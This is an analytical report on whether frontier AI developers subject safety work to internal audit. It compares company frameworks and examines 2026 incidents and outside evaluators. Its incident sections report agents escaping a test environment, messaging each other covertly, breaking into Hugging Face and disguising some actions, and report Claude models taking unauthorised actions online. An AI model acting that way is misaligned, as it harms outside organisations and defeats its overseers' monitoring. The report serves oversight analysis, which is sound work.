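Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, both name internal audit in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Amazon describe other checks, such as compliance reviews, advisory groups and approval by senior executives. A framework is good evidence of what a company has promised, because the company's lawyers will normally have read every line. But it describes a process and not the results, so it is weak evidence that anyone has done the checking.

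### Voluntary policies and legal documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and dates from 2023; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In December 2025 Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulation. Anthropic's summary of that framework covers risk categories, protection of model weights and incident response, but does not mention internal audit.

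OpenAI divides its promises in a similar way. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so it matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI made its promise of compliance reviews in its SB 53 framework, while Anthropic made its promise of a yearly outside review in its voluntary policy. Unless Anthropic's compliance framework repeats that promise, the company could probably drop the review without breaching its SB 53 duty. Investors in the newly listed company could still sue if it falsely stated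 that the review had taken place. Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid developers from lying about compliance with their frameworks.

### Microsoft and G42 name internal audit

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or act with a high degree of autonomy. Microsoft places the framework under its wider corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". The company already has an internal audit function, whose assessment the Audit Committee reviews every quarter, so the framework links an existing function to severe AI risks. This is the clearest public sign that internal audit at a large US developer covers AI safety.

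Microsoft's framework sets out several steps that an auditor could check. Microsoft first runs benchmark tests for early signs of a dangerous capability. If a model shows those signs, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates the risk from low to critical. Senior executives or their delegates then decide whether the company can release the model, using written evidence about the risk and the safeguards. An auditor could take the last five models and check whether each one had the early test, whether staff carried out the deeper assessment when they should have, and what evidence the executives had when they approved the release. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would also check whether the early test could detect a dangerous model. If the benchmark were so hard that even a dangerous model scored low, no model would reach the deeper assessment, yet the records would show that staff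 had followed every step.

However, Microsoft has not promised any particular audit. The phrase means internal audit can examine the framework, but it gives no date, frequency or list of subjects. Microsoft's auditors could leave the framework out of their plan for years and the sentence would still be true. If they follow the IIA's Standards and regard these risks as high, they should have to explain that omission to the board.

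G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) is more definite that audits will happen. G42 promises independent internal audits to verify compliance with the framework. The auditors would presumably check whether staff monitored the capabilities G42 lists, applied the safeguards for each risk level and reported incidents. Microsoft's wording allows audits to cover more than compliance.

G42 also has a Frontier AI Governance Board, which oversees its most advanced models. Its members are managers rather than company directors, and include the Chief Responsible AI Officer and the general counsel. If the auditors reported only to this board, they would be reporting to the people whose work they had checked. The word "independent" suggests that G42 intends a better arrangement, but it's unclear whether the auditors also report to the company's directors.

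These two frameworks may not be fully independent evidence of developers' views on internal audit. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board, and the companies published their frameworks at about the same time. The frameworks do show that a developer can include internal audit in a safety framework without disclosing anything sensitive.

### Anthropic's officer, reports and reviews

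Anthropic puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its policy. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, approves decisions to develop or release models, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible violations. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, held the post when AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, described the reporting system.

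A chief audit executive could not hold most of these duties, because they would create conflicts of interest. For example, if the officer approves a release and a researcher later reports that it broke the policy, the officer might receive the report, interpret the policy and judge his or her own decision.

Anthropic has taken some steps against this. Staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, but that director could also be an executive. In the version of the system that AIWI described, such reports went to Anthropic's president. The president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director, so a report to her would satisfy the current wording without reaching anyone independent of management.

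Anthropic promises to update its full board every quarter on all reports of noncompliance, substantiated or not, and to tell it promptly about any substantiated case that involves a material safety risk. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring how well its whistleblowing system works. These are good protections for employees who notice a problem.

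Most of Anthropic's reasoning about severe risks goes into its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough. After approving it, they send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors can see where staff disagreed with the conclusion. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead only when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

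Anthropic also promises to "regularly conduct an internal review of our implementation of this policy". The commitment doesn't specify who does the review, how often, or who reads the result, so the Responsible Scaling Officer's own staff could do the review and give it to the officer.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, the policy requires Anthropic to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Anthropic would pass that check even if the report relied on a test of biological knowledge that was too easy to be informative. Anthropic does not promise to publish the review or send it to the board, although it may do both.

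The policy also provides for outside experts to examine the substance of Risk Reports, on much stricter terms:

- The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the review must have no close personal relationships with anyone there.
- The trust must approve the choice of reviewer.
- Anthropic gives the reviewer the report with almost no redactions, within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days.
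- The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether the public redactions hide anything important.

This kind of review comes much closer than the yearly compliance check to assessing the quality of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic must arrange one if the trust asks for it, a power the trust gained in April 2026. It must also arrange one if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Otherwise, the company says only that it will "work toward" regular outside review. Anthropic's Transparency Hub makes the commitment sound broader, describing Risk Reports simply as subject to review by independent external parties.

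Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated AI research. If it declares the threshold met and publishes a significantly redacted report, outside review will become compulsory. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so management cannot avoid the review by disagreeing with the directors about the redactions.

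### What version 3 added and dropped

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version strengthened some checks and weakened or removed others. The table compares version 2.2, from May 2025, with version 3.4.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
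| Internal compliance reviews | More often than the yearly outside review | "Regularly", with no stated frequency |
| Audit of security | Independent validation and sample tests of controls, with findings sent to management | No such list |
| When the board learns of a decision to release a model | Before the release goes ahead | Promptly after executives approve a Risk Report |
| Reports of noncompliance | To the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a separate route for reports about the officer | A choice of recipients; quarterly updates to the board on every report |
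| Publicity for noncompliance | Periodic information about internal reports | Anthropic may give public notice of serious cases |
| Outside review of risk assessments | Expert input while Anthropic prepared them | A written public review in some cases; the trust can ask for one and approves the reviewer |

The security audit is the most relevant requirement that was dropped. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to develop plans for independent validation of its threat models and for "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". This is ordinary audit work. For example, if every request to open the model weights needs a second employee's approval, an auditor might pick 40 requests from the past six months and check that each has that approval. The findings were to go to management, and the policy did not mention the board, so it did not describe internal audit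 in the narrow sense, but an internal audit team could have done the job.

Anthropic removed the list because it no longer wanted to set detailed controls for future models in advance. It still promises to maintain or improve the protections it already had, so the security audits may well continue, but outsiders can no longer assume this from the policy.

The change in timing could also weaken the board's oversight. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to show the board and the trust their decision, the evidence and the internal criticism before a release. Under version 3.4, Risk Reports do not come with each release, and at the pace Gomez and colleagues estimate, one or two major models could come out between reports. Anthropic does promise to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and to brief the trust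 regularly. But the board can still learn of a problem with a release after customers have the model.

The rewrite also left a compliance reviewer with fewer fixed rules to check. Earlier versions said what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short, including restricting a model's release. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are public goals rather than "hard commitments", so a reviewer can report a missed target but cannot call it a breach. The older rules were specific enough for a reviewer to identify violations, and Anthropic (2026) describes a few small shortfalls that the company found when it reviewed its own adherence in 2024.

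Frequent revision also makes the reviewer's work harder. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes after the first were small, and Anthropic logs them publicly, but a reviewer covering the whole of 2026 would still have to work out which rule applied on which day. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose compliance is under review, propose each change, and the board must approve it.

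### OpenAI's advisory group and compliance reviews

OpenAI's main internal check is its Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's own safety leaders. Under the Preparedness Framework, researchers report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group reviews these reports and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

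The group is also responsible for overseeing the framework's design and the company's adherence to it. These two jobs conflict if nobody else does the second. A group that helped decide how OpenAI tests for cyberattack skills is poorly placed to find that the method is wrong, and it may be reluctant to report that it skipped a step in its own meetings. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so a later version may divide these jobs differently.

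*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, points out that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. That would make an auditor's job difficult. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests in a test. Without a standard for how effective the filter must be and how thorough the test must be, the auditor can confirm that somebody wrote a report on the filter but not that the filter was good enough.

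In its legal framework, OpenAI promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure that its risk management follows the framework. It doesn't specify who conducts the reviews or who receives the results. The phrase probably doesn't refer to internal audit, since lawyers and compliance staff belong to the second line.

OpenAI will also assess, at least every 12 months, whether the framework itself is adequate and whether it needs changes. If OpenAI finds that it has departed from the framework in a way that matters under the EU Code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. An internal auditor would examine much the same questions. However, OpenAI's legal department decides which factors the assessment considers, and the company does not promise that anyone independent will confirm the fix.

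The framework is more specific about who is told of changes to its text. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The Irish board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Directors of subsidiaries are often employees of the wider group, so this arrangement does not by itself ensure independent oversight. Presenting updates to the framework also doesn't inform either body whether staff have violated it.

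OpenAI lists the people who can propose updates to its safety framework, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The list does not include a chief audit executive, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI has none, because a careful company would not let its auditor help write the rules.

OpenAI also says ISO/IEC 42001 informs its approach, but that does not commit it to the internal audits that certification would require.

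### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Amazon

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, has led that council. His knowledge helps him judge whether a test is sound, but because the council both approves responses and reviews the process, its senior staff are checking their own decisions.

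In September 2025 Google DeepMind strengthened the analysis behind those approvals by saying it would review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. It extended this to some large-scale uses of models inside the company, which outsiders would not otherwise see. A safety case would suit an internal auditor well because it sets out the evidence for each claim, so the auditor could trace a claim back to the test data. Alphabet has an internal audit department that could do this, but Google DeepMind's framework assigns the review to its own governance bodies.

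xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) has the simplest arrangement. The company promises to review its own adherence regularly and lets employees report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It also plans to name an owner for each risk. Naming owners helps an auditor, who then knows whom to interview, but the owners are in the first line. Nothing in a promise of self-review prevents those owners from doing the reviewing.

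Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gave executives the decision on whether to release a model. The research or product team reviewed the remaining risk with specialists from other parts of the company, and a leadership team then approved the release, asked for more tests or required more safeguards. Meta's privacy programme already had independent checks, but the 2025 framework did not include similar ones. Meta has since replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

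Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) specifies more clearly than most who receives bad test results. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the team that ran the test reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders review the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will know that they work, and decide whether to release the model. Because the chief security officer also receives the report, the head of model development cannot conceal the result. But all the recipients are part of management or advise it, and the audit committee is not among them.

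### Independence, access, scope and reporting line

None of the checks inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta or Amazon is clearly independent of management, because executives or their staff carry them out. Anthropic's outside reviewers come closest to the independence of internal auditors. In one respect they are more independent, because they cannot have a financial interest in the company, while an internal auditor draws a salary and may own shares. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is also independent, but it receives evidence rather than gathering it.

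Access is a bigger problem for outside reviewers. Anthropic gives them a nearly complete Risk Report and expects to spend some time answering their questions. An internal auditor can open the test records without asking the people who wrote the report which ones matter. If researchers ran a biology test six times and reported only the two lowest scores, a reviewer reading the report would not see the other four.

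Two of Anthropic's plans could narrow that gap. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, where it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. An auditor with the right to search those logs would see all six runs of the biology test. Anthropic is also giving a team from METR "employee-like access". This is much closer to an internal auditor's access, but the company grants it and could end it, whereas an internal auditor's access comes from the board.

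Together, Anthropic's checks are fairly wide in scope. The yearly outside review covers compliance, and the review of Risk Reports, when it happens, covers the quality of the reasoning. OpenAI's yearly assessment covers both compliance and reasoning in principle. None of these checks is clearly meant to examine how the chief executive used the evidence or whether the board asked good questions before accepting a decision. Gomez and colleagues' governance-level audit would examine both.

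The frameworks are least convincing on reporting lines. Anthropic tells its board about complaints and Risk Reports, but does not promise to give the board the results of the internal review or the yearly compliance review. OpenAI shows its committee new wording for the framework, but does not mention sending the committee the compliance reviews. Both boards may receive the results privately, but a company that wanted outsiders to know that its directors get independent assurance could easily say so.

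### Whether these checks can replace internal audit

There is a reasonable case that other forms of review can substitute for internal audit, at least at Anthropic. Few professional auditors can judge whether a test for biological risk is well designed, while Anthropic's 200 readers of the unredacted Risk Report include people who can. Its outside reviewers publish their opinions, so a harsh one would put more pressure on management than a confidential audit report would. Risk Reports also come out at least twice a year, while an annual audit plan may cover a given subject only once every few years. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release.

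Supporters of this view could add that internal audit would take time that a small group of safety specialists cannot spare. If the auditors don't understand the tests, researchers will spend days explaining them and get back a report about paperwork problems such as missing signatures. The EU Code accepts an equivalent to an internal audit function, so a different set of checks could in principle do the same job.

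The main counterargument is that many of these checks start from the same document, the Risk Report. The employees, the executives, the board and the outside reviewers all read it, so if it leaves out a problem, they are all likely to miss it.

Suppose a developer's safety tests have 100 serious faults, and three checks each catch 40% of them. If the checks work independently, about 22% of the faults escape all three (60% × 60% × 60%), so together the checks catch about 78. But if half of the faults never appear in the report, the 40 that each check catches all come from the 50 that do. The three checks then catch about 50 faults together, and adding more readers won't catch the other 50.

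An internal auditor who works from the raw records could find some of those hidden faults. If the auditor caught 40% of them, the total found would rise from about 50 to 70. These figures are invented, and an auditor with poor technical skills would catch fewer. But they show why one check that uses different evidence can be worth more than several more readings of the same report.

Critics can also point to gaps in oversight between reviews. Employees report only what they happen to notice, and outside reviewers examine only the reports Anthropic has already decided to write. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to correct breaches they find, but neither assigns an independent person to confirm that the correction worked.

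The critics have the better argument about the frameworks as written. The strongest checks apply only in some circumstances, and it is unclear whether the results of the routine ones reach the board. Anthropic already pays for an outside compliance review every year. If its board chose the reviewer, let that person search the test records, widened the review to cover whether the procedures work, and received the report directly, Anthropic would have something very close to an outsourced internal audit of safety. OpenAI could do the same with its yearly assessment, with the report going to its Safety and Security Committee. Neither company would need to hire a large department or give up any of its present checks.

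Microsoft has the independent internal audit function and the reporting line. Its framework allows that function to cover severe risks, but Microsoft has not publicly committed to using it that way.

| Company and text | Words used, or their substance | Who checks | What is checked | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | "including independent internal audit" | Internal audit | The framework; no specific audit promised | Not specified for this work; the Audit Committee reviews internal audit's general assessment |
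| G42, 2025 | Independent internal audits | Internal auditors | Compliance with the framework | No clear line to the directors |
| Anthropic, July 2026: internal review | "internal review of our implementation of this policy" | Not specified | How Anthropic carries out the policy | Not specified |
| Anthropic, July 2026: yearly review | "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" | A third party | Whether Anthropic followed the main procedures | Not specified |
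| Anthropic, July 2026: review of Risk Reports | "external review" | Outside experts whom the trust approves | The report's evidence, reasoning and redactions | The public |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" | Not specified; probably legal and compliance staff | Whether risk management follows the framework | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Periodic review of implementation | The AGI Safety Council | How the company carries out the framework | Not specified |
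| xAI, August 2025 | Regular review of its own adherence | xAI itself | Adherence to the framework | Not specified |
| Meta, 2025 | Review of the remaining risk | Research or product teams and other specialists | The model's risk after safeguards | A leadership team |
| Amazon, 2025 | Review by senior leadership | Senior executives | Test results and safeguards before release | The head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers |

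## What incident reports and outside reviews show about internal checking

Incident reports can show who actually checked a developer's work, not just who was supposed to under its safety framework. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies published long explanations, and neither mentions internal audit. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are good evidence of the mistakes the companies admit but weaker evidence about anything left out.

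### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems when run as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. But OpenAI wrote in an August technical report that its staff and monitoring tools had picked up signs of trouble since late May.

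| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
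| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged more unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Poor communication was part of the problem. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' message board, which another team had seen almost six weeks earlier.

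Internal auditors don't watch systems hour by hour, so they probably wouldn't have caught the agents in July. But if they had examined how staff report strange behaviour by models in the spring, they might have found that nobody had defined which behaviour had to be reported to the security leaders. OpenAI is now writing those definitions.

Teams from across OpenAI investigated the incident and reported regularly to executives. Outside lawyers, helped by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, also took part. Companies often run investigations through lawyers partly to keep the findings confidential, so the public may never see everything CrowdStrike found.

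OpenAI says the investigation and the fixes went through its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't say when the committee learned of the incident, who told it or what it decided. OpenAI also promises "alignment audits" in the report, but these are tests of how models behave and are unrelated to an internal audit function.

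Some of the promised fixes would be easy to audit. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and expects teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert. An auditor could take three months of alerts and count how often OpenAI met both targets. OpenAI plans automated tests of its controls, but it doesn't describe anyone independent of management confirming that the fixes work, apart from the committee's general oversight.

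OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It was late to notify Australia about the Medicare portal, the online service for the country's public health insurance. A late notice can mean that staff discovered the activity late, or that they knew but nobody with authority decided to tell the people affected. An auditor would determine which happened by comparing when an employee first saw the activity, when leaders heard about it and when the notice went out.

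### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked unpaid at OpenAI's premises for six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, apart from the removals they describe, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

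The outside review by Wijk and colleagues was serious work, but it left out most of what an internal auditor would want to know. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Their findings therefore can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why the warning in May went no further.

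The two reports also leave unclear whether agents can alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if they concern different records, but an auditor who planned to rely on such transcripts would first have to establish which ones agents could alter.

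METR has since argued for fuller investigations to find the root causes of an incident and check whether the developer's fixes address them. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests took place in another organisation's environment, which had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

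Anthropic found the first three incidents in its records only after OpenAI's failure prompted it to look. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar notes that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

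Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives that criticism some support. The company admits that it had generally run automated reviews only after tests ended, and only on a sample of the transcripts. In April it had started a company-wide drive to improve security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work. Anthropic acknowledges that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

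Those criteria could show whether a team had finished its assigned work, but not whether the company had left something out of the plan. Internal auditors normally start from a list of everything the company does, so they would have been more likely to ask who watched the models at outside test sites. They could also have failed to ask if nobody had listed those sites.

Anthropic's own staff investigated, and the company planned an independent review by METR. The August post doesn't mention the board. In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its "pre-release auditing" had given no warning of misalignment this severe (behaviour this far from what the company intended). Here too "auditing" means testing a model, so the phrase isn't evidence that Anthropic has an internal audit function.

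### Lapses in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic disclosed a longer failure in its August Risk Report. The company uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity practitioner's blog, adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a past risk assessment because of it.

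Anthropic had published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. Its writers didn't know about the gap, so directors and outside reviewers who relied on the report could not have learned of it there. An auditor could have found the gap with a fairly simple test, by listing every route people use to reach the models and checking that the filters ran on a sample of them.

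Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse. But outsiders can't tell from the disclosure alone whether the team in charge of the filters or someone independent of that team found the lapse.

In the August post Anthropic also described problems with its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Some of these tasks reward a model for cheating, and automated monitors flag them for a person to review. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training too long. The owners of the environments did much of the repair work, while specialist teams rebuilt the review process. An internal auditor could add to this by having someone who had no part in the original decisions review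 50 of the dismissed warnings.

Anthropic found much smaller shortfalls when it reviewed its compliance in 2024. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A missed deadline is easier to spot than a missing filter because the date is in the policy, while someone has to realise that a filter should be there before they can notice its absence.

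### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which also calls for external auditors or evaluators.

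Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, embedded evaluators should be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and releases its models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and acknowledges that the industry has not yet settled standards for access, reporting and funding.

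Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. This is a strong objection. Anthropic's payment for the evaluation is a smaller concern, since companies pay their internal auditors too. But a board is supposed to protect internal auditors from managers who dislike their findings. If Accenture earned far more from the partnership than from the evaluation, it would have a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic's management, and the board could do little about that.

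METR has fewer conflicts of this kind. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

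CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, which internal auditors normally cannot do. Anthropic can still redact some material, including customer data, certain details of model architecture and legally privileged information. If its lawyers commissioned an investigation of a future incident, some findings might be privileged and so be left out of METR's reports.

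METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show why access matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, also drew on extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

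Readers could not fully check METR's related work on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. "We redacted a lot", Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued, reasonably, that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster. NDTV identifies him as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve the Risk Reports.

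On 9 October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and promised details in the coming weeks, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says that an internal investigation found the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in an open letter. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors.

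The researchers reject this account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him orally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also wrote that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email.

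Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person. He also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. That would also fit OpenAI's account, though the researchers deny being the source of the press article in question. OpenAI has not published its evidence in these statements, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

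Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness of outside review. METR relies on employees, whom management can dismiss, to explain the records and point out what is missing. If staff now think talking to evaluators is risky, METR could learn less even with broad formal access.

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. If the committee had an internal audit team, it could ask the team to check whether OpenAI had treated this case the same way as earlier breaches of the same policy.

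### What these accounts can't settle

A developer can invite METR to review its work whether or not it has internal audit, so an outside review doesn't prove that internal audit exists. Outside review also can't fully replace internal audit. The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident, for example, had no mandate to return six months later and check whether the fixes had worked.

An incident report that doesn't mention internal audit is only weak evidence that the company lacks it. Engineers and lawyers write these reports within weeks, while internal auditors would often examine the response later. For example, Anthropic has a board, but its August post mentions neither the board nor internal audit.

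OpenAI's omission is somewhat more informative, because its report describes who oversees safety. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 40% of companies whose internal audit covers safety would mention it in such a description, and that 2% of the others would falsely claim it. Silence would then lower a 50% estimate that OpenAI's internal audit covers safety to about 38%. For a post like Anthropic's, which barely discusses governance, 10% might be fairer than 40%, and the estimate would fall only to about 48%.

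The embedded evaluators could provide much better evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the company's safety practices and risk management, so METR could ask whether anyone inside Anthropic audits safety for the board, and publish the answer.
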